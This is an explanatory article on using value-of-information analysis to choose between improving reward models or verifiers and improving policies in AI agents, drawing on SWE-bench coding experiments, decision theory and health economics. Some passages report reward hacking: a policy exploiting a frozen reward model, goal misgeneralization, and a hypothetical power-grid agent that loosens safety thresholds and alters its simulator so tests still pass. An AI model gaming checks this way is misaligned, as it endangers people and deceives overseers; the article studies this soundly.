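# Using value-of-information analysis to choose between work on reward models and work on policies

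## Judges, policies and the choice between improving them

Value-of-information analysis is a method from decision theory for estimating how much a decision-maker would gain by learning something before choosing. Its best-known quantity, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), is the expected gain from learning the uncertain facts before deciding. The method suits choices about research, since research costs money and its results may not change what anyone does. People who build AI agents or try to make them safe face such a choice, because many agents have one component that acts and another that scores the results. When such an agent fails, either component may be at fault, and effort spent on the wrong one may be wasted.

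### A coding agent and its verifier

Coding agents show the two components clearly. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3-Coder make sixteen attempts at each of 500 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real issues from open-source software. Each attempt produced a patch, or proposed change to the code. A developer will apply only one patch per bug, so the researchers used two other language models to choose among the sixteen. One explored the project's code and wrote a checklist for the bug, weighting each item from 1 to 3. The other marked each patch pass or fail on every item. A patch's score was the weighted share of items it passed, and the highest-scoring patch was selected.

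Qwen3-Coder is the policy in this arrangement, meaning that it chooses actions or produces candidate answers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) formally defines a policy as a function that maps the history of actions and observations to a probability distribution over the next action. A coding agent's actions include opening a file, editing it and running a command.

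The checklist system is a judge, which is any component that scores actions or outcomes. A reward model is a judge learned from human or AI feedback, and developers use it to train a policy or to select among its outputs. A verifier is a judge that checks whether a candidate is correct. It need not be learned, and can be a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. Usage is loose. For example, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) treat "reward model" and "verifier that does not run the code" as synonyms in *SWE-RM*.

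An oracle is a perfect or ground-truth substitute for one component, available only in an experiment. In SWE-bench, hidden tests that the agent never sees can serve as an oracle judge. Raghavendra and colleagues compared ways of choosing one of the sixteen patches for each bug. Choosing at random solved 39.6% of the bugs, choosing with the checklist solved 54.2%, and choosing with the hidden tests solved 65.6%. No judge could have done better with those patches, because none of the sixteen passed for the other 34.4% of bugs. The hidden tests are still slightly imperfect. When a language model reviewed the checklist's objections to patches that passed the tests but scored badly on the checklist, it classed 54% of the objections as substantive, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case.

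### The judge's two jobs

In the example, the policy produces candidates while the agent is running, and the judge selects one. A judge can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where the policy makes many attempts, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers often use one model for both purposes. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that verifiers trained to choose patches can be reused as reward models.

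Different mistakes matter when a judge selects patches than when it provides reward for training. Suppose six of sixteen patches are correct, and a judge puts one of the six at the top but ranks the other five below several wrong ones. It has selected perfectly, but using its rankings as reward would teach the policy to prefer some wrong patches to correct ones. Errors also tend to grow in training, because the policy changes in response to them. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment on Atari games in which researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual game score plummeted.

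Shum and colleagues had two verifiers that looked equally good at selecting patches, one raising the share of solved bugs by 4.7 percentage points and the other by 4.5. When used as the reward in training, the first supported steady improvement, while the second made training unstable until it collapsed. The first verifier separated correct from incorrect attempts more reliably across the whole range of scores. It was also about three times better calibrated, meaning that its scores were closer to the real chance of an attempt being correct. The result shows that a judge can be good at selection and still be unsuitable for training, but it is one comparison between two early, small-scale models, so it cannot show how often this happens.

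### Two failures that look alike

A judge can reject correct work, as happened with Django-11734, a bug in the web framework Django that is listed in SWE-bench. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to write verifiers for tasks like this one, gave them the same information a solver would get, and ran each verifier on patches whose correctness was already known. One verifier, written by GPT-6-astra, rejected any patch that touched a file named `__init__.py`. The task doesn't forbid such a change, and the reference repair edits a file with that name. The verifier therefore rejected all four valid patches (one repair and some surface variants of it) before running any code. GPT-6-astra had tested its verifier beforehand and, after some technical fixes, got the intended results. But its example of a correct repair edited a different file, so the test didn't expose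 the restriction. The researchers supplied the patches, so no policy was under test, but the verifier would also have rejected the same repair if an agent had written it.

Verifiers often reject valid solutions. Across 19 models, they accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid ones. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed closely, most of the wrongful rejections came from verifiers that rejected everything they were given.

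For another Django bug, django-14315, the failure came earlier, when coding agents wrote the patches. Django's command for opening a database shell launched it with an empty set of environment variables instead of passing on the existing ones. A full fix requires changes to both the code that prepares the variables and the code that launches the shell. In *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected six coding agents' patches for this bug. Some agents fixed only the preparation code, others fixed only the launch code, and the rest added tests or comments without completing the fix. All six patches failed, so even a perfect judge could not have chosen a correct one.

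Telling these cases apart requires seeing all the candidates and grading them reliably. Knowing only that the agent did not fix the bug is not enough. Yang and colleagues graded the six agents' patches and found that together they contained a correct repair for 443 of 500 bugs, compared with 396 for the best single agent. Choosing better among the submitted patches would not have fixed any of the remaining 57 bugs.

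### The diagnostic question and the allocation question

The diagnostic question is whether value is lost because the policy fails to produce something good or because the judge fails to recognise or reward it. The allocation question is where the next unit of research or human checking should go. It is easy to move from the first question to the second without noticing.

Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, gives a test for whether to improve the reward function or the algorithm that optimises it. Suppose a learning algorithm lands a helicopter less well than a human pilot does. A reward function *R* scores each flight path, and the algorithm searches for a path with a high score. The test compares *R* for the human's path with *R* for the algorithm's. If the human's path scores higher, the reward function has ranked the two correctly, and the algorithm has failed to find the better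 one. If it scores the same or lower, the reward function is at fault. Ng recommends improving whichever part failed. In his example of a speech recogniser, the scoring function causes 95% of the errors and the search for a high-scoring sentence causes 5%, so improving the search can remove only about 5% of the errors.

That is a good argument for leaving the search alone, but a weaker one for working on the scoring function. The 95% figure is an upper limit on what such work could achieve, and it comes with no estimate of how much of that anyone knows how to achieve or what resources it would take. The same problem appears in the coding literature. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) compares its verifier's choices with perfect choices and treats the shortfall as room for improvement in reward modelling. That room exists, but the comparison doesn't show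 whether six months of work would close a tenth of the shortfall or most of it.

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, treated "How does the system fail?" and "How to improve the system?" as separate questions. Their system wrote captions for images. A detector listed words for the things it recognised, a language model turned the words into candidate captions, and a reranker, which is a judge in the sense used here, picked one. The researchers paid people online to correct each component's output, choosing corrections that resembled improvements the designers could plausibly build, and measured how much the final captions improved. Correcting the detector improved the captions by 18%, correcting the language model by 3%, and correcting the reranker by 27%. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

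Some corrections made the captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear in glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When that word was removed, the language model produced a caption about a person, because it gave a bear in glasses a low probability. Correcting the detector's error alone therefore did harm. Policies and judges are connected in a similar way. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that the capability of the model that made the errors affects how easily a verifier detects them, so work on the policy changes the problem that the judge has to solve.

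A weakness in one component may also be easier to fix by improving the other. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained either a policy or a reward model on one kind of task, then tested it on others. A policy trained on household tasks in a simulated home gained 36.5 points on those tasks and lost 33.2 on simulated science experiments. A reward model trained on the same household tasks, and used to pick the best of five attempts, gained only 7.0 points on them but left the science score almost unchanged. Training on online shopping raised a policy's shopping score by 3.6 points and lowered its score on each of the other tasks by more than 30, while the reward model improved scores on all three. Which component is better to improve therefore depends on the tasks the agent will meet, and a count of past failures on the household tasks would not show which one to choose.

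The right allocation also depends on prices. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied how to split a fixed annotation budget between demonstrations, which a policy imitates, and data for a later stage of learning from preferences or rewards. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) had posed much the same problem. This split only roughly matches the one between policy and judge, because in the method that Wang and colleagues used most, preference data train the policy directly, with no separate reward model. They trained models on different splits and compared the results, without diagnosing any failure. For most tasks, a band covering 55% to 75% of the possible splits came within 10% of the best result. The band changed when the relative cost of the two kinds of data changed, so prices can alter the right allocation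 even if the system's faults stay the same.

Some failures can also be fixed without improving either the judge or the policies. Yang and colleagues solved django-14315 this way, even though all six policies had written bad patches and so seemed to be what needed improving. They used a short deterministic program that looked for edits recurring across the failed patches. Each of the two necessary changes appeared in three of the six, and the program combined them into a patch that passed.

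### What the distinction means for alignment

Leike and colleagues split alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their designers and users intend, into learning what to achieve and learning how to achieve it. The reward model handles the first part and the policy handles the second. If the reward model scores unwanted behaviour highly, the policy may exploit the error, and the remedy in principle is a better reward model. If the reward is right but the behaviour is still wrong, the cause may be too little exploration, stalled training or conditions that changed after training. More human feedback on outcomes will not necessarily fix any of these.

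*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) draws a related distinction between outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intended. Inner alignment means closing the gap between the training objective and the objective that the trained system pursues. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the inner problem to any learned system that competently pursues a wrong goal in new conditions, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that this can happen even when the designers have specified the goal perfectly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that learned to collect keys for opening boxes. In a new setting, it kept skilfully collecting keys even though most of them had no box to open. A perfect judge of box-opening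 during training would not by itself have prevented this.

Real failures do not always fall clearly on one side. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, warns that people classify the same failure inconsistently, partly because a flaw on one side can cause a flaw on the other.

The choice of component can also determine whether an improvement helps at all. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that if an agent plans with a biased reward model, a better world model may only make it plan more competently towards the wrong goal. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A very capable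 agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds, and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A much less capable agent with the same reward would struggle to get any change accepted. In this case, improving the policy would raise the measured reward but make a blackout more likely.

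## Value of information, value of control and value of implementation

A better judge helps an agent choose well among its candidates, while a better policy gives it better candidates. Decision analysts measure these gains separately. Alongside the value of information, they calculate a value of control, the gain from changing the uncertain facts instead of only learning them. Health economists have added a value of implementation, the gain from acting fully on what one already knows.

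### What a perfect judge is worth

Suppose an agent has two answers to a problem, A and B, and can submit only one. A is right with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3. With probability 0.2, neither is right. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0. Without more information, the agent should submit A, and it will be right half the time.

With a perfect judge, which identifies the right answer whenever there is one, the agent submits A in the 50% of cases where A is right and B in the 30% where B is right, so it succeeds 80% of the time. The EVPI is therefore 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. All of this gain comes from the cases where B is right, because the agent would have submitted A without the judge.

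In general, let *a* be an action, θ the uncertain facts, and *U*(*a*, θ) the value of taking that action when those are the facts. Then:

EVPI = E[max over *a* of *U*(*a*, θ)] − max over *a* of E[*U*(*a*, θ)]

E is the average over the possible facts, weighted by their probabilities. In the first term, the decision-maker learns the facts and then picks the best action for them. In the second, it has to pick the single action that does best on average.

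Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out this kind of calculation in their 1961 textbook *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. Ronald Howard developed it in his 1966 paper "Information Value Theory", which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard wanted a measure that accounted for consequences, because Claude Shannon's information theory depends only on probabilities. In Shannon's theory, news of a ruinous stock market loss carries as much information as news of an unusual supper if the two are equally unlikely.

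Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an uncertain fact for a fee, and asked how large a fee would be worth paying. For a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk, it is the average payoff from deciding with the fact known minus the average payoff from deciding without it. No real experiment can reveal more about the fact than the clairvoyant, so this fee is also the most worth spending on experiments to learn it. Howard compared the clairvoyant to the Carnot engine, the idealised heat engine against which engineers measure real ones.

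Often a decision-maker can learn only some of the facts. Call these φ. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is:

EVPPI = E over φ of [max over *a* of E[*U* | φ]] − max over *a* of E[*U*]

Here the decision-maker learns φ, picks the action that is best on average given φ, and stays uncertain about the rest. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) has the same form but replaces φ with the result of an imperfect study or with a noisy signal. An unreliable judge provides a noisy signal, so its value to an agent that uses it well is an EVSI.

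### Facts that cannot change the choice

Suppose the agent could learn whether at least one of its two answers is right, but not which one. This would tell it whether it has any chance of success, but it would submit A in either case, so the information is worth nothing. *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the general rule that learning a fact has zero value if the best decision is the same whatever the fact turns out to be. For the same reason, a judge that scores an answer after the agent has submitted it is worth nothing to that decision, however accurate the judge is.

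The result depends on the agent's options. Suppose it can also decline to answer, which is worth 0, and a wrong answer is now worth −1. Without information, submitting A has an expected value of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, no better than declining. If the agent knows whether a right answer is present, it can submit A only when there is one and otherwise decline. It is then right 50% of the time, wrong 30% of the time and declines 20% of the time, for an expected value of 0.2. Detecting cases with no right answer therefore becomes valuable once the agent has a better option than answering them.

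One can sometimes tell that an observation is worthless without knowing any probabilities. Researchers in AI safety often draw an agent's situation as an influence diagram, a graph that shows which facts, decisions and payoffs affect one another. An observation is worthless if, given everything else the agent sees when it decides, it carries no information about any payoff that the decision can affect. Removing one worthless observation may expose another, so one has to repeat the test. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, proved that in a broad class of diagrams every observation of the environment that remains would be valuable under some choice of probabilities and payoffs. Their simplest example is an agent that earns 1 if it matches a random bit and 0 otherwise. Seeing the bit raises the agent's expected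 payoff from 0.5 to 1, so the observation is worth 0.5.

### Why the values of separate facts do not add up

In the two-answer example, learning only whether A is right is worth 0.3, because the agent can then submit A if it is right and B otherwise, which gives the full 0.8. Learning only whether B is right is also worth 0.3, by the same reasoning. Learning both facts is worth 0.3 rather than 0.6, because either one is enough to make the best choice.

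Facts can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the company bids below the rival, it wins and earns its bid minus its cost. A bid of *b* wins with probability 1 − *b*/2 and earns *b* − 1/2 on average when it wins. The expected profit is the product of the two, which is largest at *b* = 5/4, where it equals 27/96.

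If the clairvoyant reveals the company's own cost, *p*, the best bid becomes 1 + *p*/2 and the expected profit rises to 28/96, so the information is worth only 1/96. The gain is small because the company can only adjust its price and still wins just three times in eight. If the clairvoyant reveals the rival bid instead, the company bids just below it when the rival bid is above 1/2, the company's average cost, and otherwise stays out. Expected profit doubles to 54/96, so this information is worth 27/96.

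The rival bid has only twice the range of the cost, yet knowing the bid is 27 times as valuable as knowing the cost. Howard explains that a company that knows the rival bid can control whether it wins. How uncertain someone is about a fact is therefore a poor guide to how much they would gain by learning it.

Knowing both facts gives an expected profit of 56/96, so together they are worth 29/96. That is 1/96 more than the sum of their separate values, because the company can now bid exactly when the rival bid exceeds its cost. Likewise, for an agent with several weak components, adding up the gains from perfecting each one separately can overstate or understate the gain from perfecting them all.

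### Imperfect judges

Suppose the judge in the two-answer example names the right answer with probability *q* when there is one, and names the wrong answer the rest of the time. An agent that always chooses the answer the judge names succeeds with probability 0.8*q*. If *q* = 0.8, the agent's success rate is 0.64 and the EVSI is 0.14, less than half the value of a perfect judge.

If the judge is right 60% of the time, an agent that always obeys it succeeds with probability 0.48, which is worse than submitting A every time. An ideal user, meaning one that draws the correct conclusions from a signal and then takes the best action, would ignore this judge. When the judge names B, there are two ways this could have come about with a right answer present:

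- B is right and the judge has recognised it, with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.
- A is right and the judge has made a mistake, with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

A is still the better choice even when the judge names B, so the ideal user always submits A, succeeds half the time and gains nothing from the judge.

The judge is useful when *q* is above 0.625 or below 0.375. Below 0.375, an ideal user can gain by doing the opposite of what the judge recommends, so with only two answers, a judge that is always wrong is as valuable as one that is always right.

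An improvement can therefore be worth a lot if it is perfect and little or nothing if it falls somewhat short. Matheson and Matheson (2005), in *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, warn that this can mislead an analyst who calculates only the value of perfection. They propose rating the quality of an imperfect intervention from 0 to 1 to show how fast its value falls as quality drops. In the two-answer example, no value is left by the time the judge's accuracy has fallen from 100% to 62.5%.

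### Blackwell's result

Free information never harms an ideal user, because the user can always ignore it. David Blackwell proved a stronger result about when one source of information is better than another for every purpose. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) considers a decision-maker who observes the result of an experiment and then acts. Experiment α is more informative than experiment β if, in every decision problem, the decision-maker can achieve with α any expected losses it can achieve with β.

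Blackwell showed that experiment α is more informative than experiment β if one can imitate β by adding random noise to the result of α. Anyone who has run α can add the noise and act as they would have on β, so they can do at least as well. He also proved the converse, that such noise exists if α is more informative, for problems with two possible states of the world. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended the equivalence to experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

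For example, randomly reversing one in three verdicts of the judge that is right 80% of the time produces a judge that is right 60% of the time, since 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. The 80% judge is therefore at least as good as the 60% judge for every ideal user, whatever the payoffs.

Many pairs of judges cannot be ranked this way. Suppose judge X always recognises A when A is right, but recognises B only half the time when B is right. Judge Y always recognises B when B is right, but recognises A only 70% of the time when A is right. An agent that obeys either judge succeeds 65% of the time. If a right B were worth 2 instead of 1, the agent would get 0.8 with X and 0.95 with Y. If a right A were worth 2 and a right B worth 1, it would get 1.15 with X and 1.0 with Y. Neither judge is better for every purpose, so a single accuracy score is not enough to decide which one to build. Similarly,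 the verifiers that Shum and colleagues compared were almost equally good at selecting patches but not at supplying reward.

Blackwell's result also implies that a judge that sees only what the policy has seen can't help an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses Blackwell's theorem to prove this for explanations of AI predictions, such as a display of which features of an X-ray led a model to its diagnosis. A program computes the explanation from the X-ray and the prediction, so an ideal decision-maker who already has both gains nothing from it.

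The same reasoning applies to a language model that reads a patch and gives its opinion, if the policy had access to everything the model reads. Strictly, it applies even to running a test whose code the policy can see, because the outcome follows from the patch, the test and the machine that runs them. Real agents gain from such judges because they can't work out everything that follows from what they have seen. A reasoner with unlimited computing power might have no uncertainty left for a judge to remove, so the probabilities in the two-answer example have to describe the agent's uncertainty after the thinking it can actually do.

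### The clairvoyant and the wizard

Shachter and Heckerman, in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, define the value of control as the most a decision-maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control an uncertain quantity in the best possible way. A clairvoyant could only reveal that quantity. In the two-answer example, a wizard could make A right every time, so the agent would always succeed. Perfect control is therefore worth 0.5, compared with 0.3 for perfect information. The extra 0.2 comes from the cases where neither answer was right and no judge could help.

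A weaker wizard might act only when both answers are wrong. If it repairs A in those cases, A is right 70% of the time, and an agent with no judge gains 0.2 by submitting A as before. If it repairs B instead, each answer is right half the time, so an agent with no judge still succeeds half the time and gains nothing. But a perfect judge would now raise the agent's success rate to 1.0, so the EVPI rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Some improvements to the candidates are therefore valuable only alongside a better judge.

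Control of a quantity is usually worth at least as much as information about it, but can be worth less when the quantity is evidence of something else that matters to the decision. *The Value of Information and Control* describes a decision-maker who cannot hear a building's fire alarm, but may get a report that people are leaving, and must decide whether to call for help. Someone may have tampered with the alarm. Controlling tampering is slightly better than finding out about it before acting, with an expected utility of −20.7 for the best plan rather than −20.9. Smoke is different, because it is evidence of fire. A decision-maker who sets the level of smoke without knowing whether there is a fire gets −23.2, which is worse than the −22.6 it gets with no control, because it can no longer use the smoke to detect a fire.

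Shachter and Heckerman describe a similar problem with a sales forecast. A shop must decide how much to stock before it knows the demand. It would like a forecast of high demand, but forcing the forecast to be high would tell it nothing about what customers will buy. What the shop needs is a forecast that follows demand more closely. Shachter and Heckerman therefore distinguish two quantities:

- The value of do is the gain from fixing an uncertain quantity at its best level.
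- The value of control is the gain from choosing how the quantity responds to its causes.

For the forecast, the value of do is zero. The value of control can be as high as the value of clairvoyance about demand if the forecast can take as many values as demand. The same is true of a judge. A developer gains nothing by forcing a verifier to pass every patch, but may gain a lot by making its verdicts depend more closely on whether the patch works.

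They also define a value of revelation, which is how much better off a decision-maker is when they observe that a quantity has taken its best value. Their example is income tax. Someone who can choose to pay no tax keeps their whole income, but someone who learns that they will pay no tax has probably lost their job. All three measures agree when the causes of a quantity affect the outcome only through that quantity, as when exposure to a disease affects health only by causing infection.

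The distinction matters when studying agents from their logs. Suppose an agent does better on tasks where its judge is accurate. The judge may be accurate on those tasks because they are easy, and the agent would then have done well on them anyway. Finding out what a more accurate judge would add requires changing the judge while keeping the tasks the same.

Control can also have side effects. Shachter and Heckerman recall the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for wealth and receives it through the death of his son. They also give the example of a software upgrade that fixes old bugs and introduces new ones. Matheson and Matheson call an intervention pure if it affects the rest of the situation only through the quantity it is meant to change. Work on a policy is rarely pure, since a more capable policy may make errors that are harder for the judge to detect. The two-answer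 wizard leaves the judge's accuracy unchanged, so its value is a guide to real policy work only if the judge is as accurate on the new policy's answers as on the old one's.

### Acting on what is already known

The formulas for EVPI and EVSI assume that the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. Doctors don't always do so, even when an official body has told them which treatment to use. *The Value of Implementation and the Value of Information* (Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher, 2008) therefore treats the gain from learning more about a treatment and the gain from getting doctors to follow the existing evidence as separate quantities. According to *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*, a review of such methods in health economics, this paper was the first to weigh the two gains against each other, and 16 of the studies found by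 the review used its approach.

The same split applies to an agent that sometimes disregards a good judge. Suppose the agent follows a perfect judge 75% of the time and submits A the rest of the time. Its success rate is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.725. Fenwick and colleagues compare four situations, which have these success rates in the two-answer example:

| | No judge | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
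| Agent follows the judge 75% of the time | 0.5 | 0.725 |
| Agent always follows the judge | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The EVPI is the difference along the bottom row, 0.3, because it assumes that the agent always acts on what it learns. The difference along the top row is 0.225. Fenwick and colleagues call this the realisable EVPI, the part that a decision-maker would gain without any effort to change its behaviour. The value of implementation is the difference between the rows, which with a perfect judge is 0.8 − 0.725 = 0.075.

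Without a judge, the value of implementation is zero, since the agent already submits A every time. Before a good judge exists, training the agent to follow judges would therefore appear to have no value. Other agents could gain from better implementation immediately. For example, an agent that submitted B two times in five for no good reason would succeed only 42% of the time, and could gain 0.08 without learning anything new.

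Fenwick and colleagues applied their method to guidance from NICE, the body that advises the UK's National Health Service on treatments. Their models were simplified and served mainly as demonstrations, but the results differed sharply between treatments. The figures below are totals for all the patients expected over eight years:

| Treatment | NICE's advice | Actual practice | Value of perfect information | Value of perfect implementation |
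|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlistat for obesity | Use, with conditions | About 50% of eligible patients received it | £2.0 million | £6.8 million |
| Zanamivir for influenza | Use for high-risk patients | About 0.3% of eligible patients received it | £5.6 million | £6.6 million |
| Preventive removal of wisdom teeth | Do not use | About 80% of patients had it anyway | Close to zero | £5.7 million |

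For orlistat, the expected net benefit was £82 per patient at the actual level of use. It would have been £163 if every eligible patient had received the drug, and £187 if the health service had also known for certain when the drug was worth its cost. Most of the possible gain would therefore have come from changing what doctors did. For wisdom teeth, more research would have been a waste of money because there was almost nothing left to learn, although many patients were getting the wrong treatment.

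These calculations assume that new evidence has no effect on practice by itself, which makes the realisable EVPI zero. When Fenwick and colleagues relaxed this assumption, the realisable EVPI could be positive or negative. It is negative if information makes people's decisions worse. For example, stronger evidence that a drug works may lead doctors to prescribe it more, even if it costs too much for its benefit. Grimm et al. argue that ignoring imperfect uptake can make analysts overestimate the value of further research, and recommend adjusting for how uptake changes over time.

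Information can also fail to help an AI agent that has it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, distinguish between the value an ideal reader could get from an agent's stored memory and the value the actual reader gets. In their example, an agent plans three linked projects. The first may already be complete, the second may have a valid audit, and the third can go ahead only if both conditions hold. Each condition holds with probability 1/2. The loss is 1/4 for each mistake about the first two projects and 1/2 for a mistake about the third.

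With no memory, the lowest expected loss is 3/8. A memory that records only whether the first project is complete allows a loss of 1/4, so it is potentially worth 1/8. But an agent that falls back on a default plan whenever either fact is missing still has a loss of 3/8, so it gains nothing from this memory, even though the memory contains the right answer for the first project. Lin and colleagues call the gap between an agent's loss and the lowest loss its memory allows "implementation regret".

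The realised value of information can be negative for an agent, as it can for doctors. For example, the agent that obeys the 60% judge does 0.02 worse than it would with no judge, and experiments have found critics that harm real agents. People may also fail to benefit from information that could help them. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI assistance, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. They recommend first calculating how much an ideal user could gain from the information, then measuring how much real users gain. If an ideal user could gain only a little, no presentation of the information will help much. If an ideal user could gain a lot but real users gain little, the problem may be how people use what they see.

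### Which kind of value an improvement has

Most of these definitions come from work on companies and hospitals, and applying them to the components of an AI agent takes some interpretation.

A better verifier has information value when it helps to choose among candidates that already exist. Building it is an act of control, but the developer controls the quality of a signal. As with the shop's forecast, the verifier can be worth no more than knowing the truth, which here means knowing which candidates are right.

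The gain also depends on what the new verifier replaces. In the two-answer example, an agent with the 80% judge already has 0.14 of the possible 0.3 gain, so a perfect judge adds only 0.16. In the experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, the hidden tests beat a random choice by 26 percentage points but beat the checklist by only about 11, so the remaining value of information was about 11 points. The EVPI for choosing a research project differs from both figures because the uncertain facts include how much each project would achieve.

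If developers also use the verifier as a source of reward in training, the verifier changes the policy and therefore the candidate answers. The gain is then partly a value of control, and developers can't calculate it from a fixed set of answers.

A more capable policy usually has control value because it changes how often the candidates are right. Six coding agents all failed to fix one Django bug, so information about their patches had no value, and any gain had to come from changing the candidates.

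Whether an improvement provides information or control depends on whose decision one is analysing. Suppose a new policy writes better patches because it reads more of the project's code before editing. The improvement is a matter of control for a judge choosing among finished patches, because the options are better, but the extra reading is information for the policy deciding what to edit. *The Value of Information and Control* treats gathering information as an action like any other. In its fire-alarm example, checking for smoke lowers utility by 20 and brings no direct reward, but it is worth doing after a report of people leaving the building because it leads to a better decision about calling for help.

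An implementation loss occurs when an agent has the information it needs and is able to act on it but doesn't. This can be hard to distinguish from a lack of information or ability. One test is to tell the agent the right action. If it then succeeds, it probably lacked the information or could not work out what followed from the information it had. If it still fails, it may be unable to carry out the action, or it may be able to but not do it. Checking whether it reliably performs the same action in other situations can help show which.

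An agent may also fail to take the right action because it is pursuing a different goal. Fenwick and colleagues list different incentives among the reasons why doctors don't follow guidance, and an agent that has learned the wrong goal is in a similar position. It may make full use of what it knows, but for an end its designers didn't intend. By the designers' standards, this is a failure of implementation, and giving the agent more information won't necessarily reduce it. In the power-grid example of Marklund and colleagues, understanding the simulator more accurately would only have made it easier for the agent to alter it and pass its tests.

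## What replacing a component with a perfect one measures

The builders of an AI agent seldom have the probabilities and payoffs needed to calculate a value of information, but they can often run an experiment instead. In oracle substitution, they replace one component with a perfect version (an oracle), keep the rest of the agent fixed and measure the change in performance. Under certain conditions, that change is a value of information. Otherwise, it can include a value of control or a value of implementation.

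### The two-by-two experiment

Let *J*(policy, judge) be the agent's average performance with a given policy and judge, such as the share of bugs it fixes. A component's substitution gap is the agent's performance with the oracle minus its performance with the existing component:

- The judge's gap is *J*(policy, perfect judge) − *J*(policy, judge).
- The policy's gap is *J*(perfect policy, judge) − *J*(policy, judge).

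The full experiment has four cells, because it also includes the agent with a perfect policy and a perfect judge. That cell shows whether perfecting both components gains exactly the sum of the two gaps.

Researchers who know the right answers can easily simulate a perfect judge. It picks a correct candidate whenever there is one, so its success rate equals coverage, the probability that at least one of *N* sampled candidates is correct. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) had a small language model answer 512 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, 32 times each. Answers picked at random were right 20.9% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those picked by a perfect judge.

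Hou then made the judge worse by reversing some of its verdicts at random. With 10% reversed, the success rate fell to 53.1%, and the judge's substitution gap was 24 percentage points. With 30% reversed, the success rate was 28.7% and the gap was 48 points. Even a 10% error rate can lower the success rate this much because wrong answers often outnumber right ones. If 2 of the 32 answers are right, a judge that reverses 10% of its verdicts accepts, on average, 3 wrong answers and only 1.8 right ones.

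A perfect policy produces only correct candidates. If the judge has to pick one of them, the agent always succeeds, so there is no need to run the experiment. A judge that can reject every candidate may still cause a failure, as some of the verifiers that Yin and colleagues tested would have.

### When the judge's gap is a value of information

Suppose that *J* measures what the developer cares about. The judge's gap is then the value of information that the existing judge fails to capture, provided that:

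- the oracle reveals only which candidates are right,
- the candidates stay the same, and
- the agent makes the best possible use of whatever scores it receives.

The judge's gap equals the EVPI about the candidates minus the EVSI of the existing judge. Let *J*₀ be the best performance the agent could achieve with no judge. The EVPI is *J*(policy, perfect judge) − *J*₀, and the EVSI is *J*(policy, judge) − *J*₀. Subtracting the EVSI from the EVPI cancels *J*₀ and leaves *J*(policy, perfect judge) − *J*(policy, judge), which is the judge's gap.

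Many oracles give more information than whether a candidate is right or wrong. In one test in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026), a language model plans a route across a grid and a perfect simulator checks it. If the plan fails, the simulator reports which step hit a wall, or that the route stopped short of the goal, and the model writes a corrected plan. The new plan was not among the original candidates, so some of the gain is value of control.

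*Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced an agent's checking step with an oracle that always produced the right answer. The measured gain from intervening rose 4.5-fold on GSM8K and barely changed on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The paper treats this as suggestive evidence that poor checking had limited the gain on GSM8K. The experiment also changed the training signal and retrained the models, so the result does not prove that explanation.

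The condition that scores be used well is easy to overlook. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed a coding agent that fixed 32.5% of bugs from SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each. When a language model scored the patches and the agent submitted only those that scored at least 0.5, it fixed 25.1%. The filter had rejected correct patches, and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

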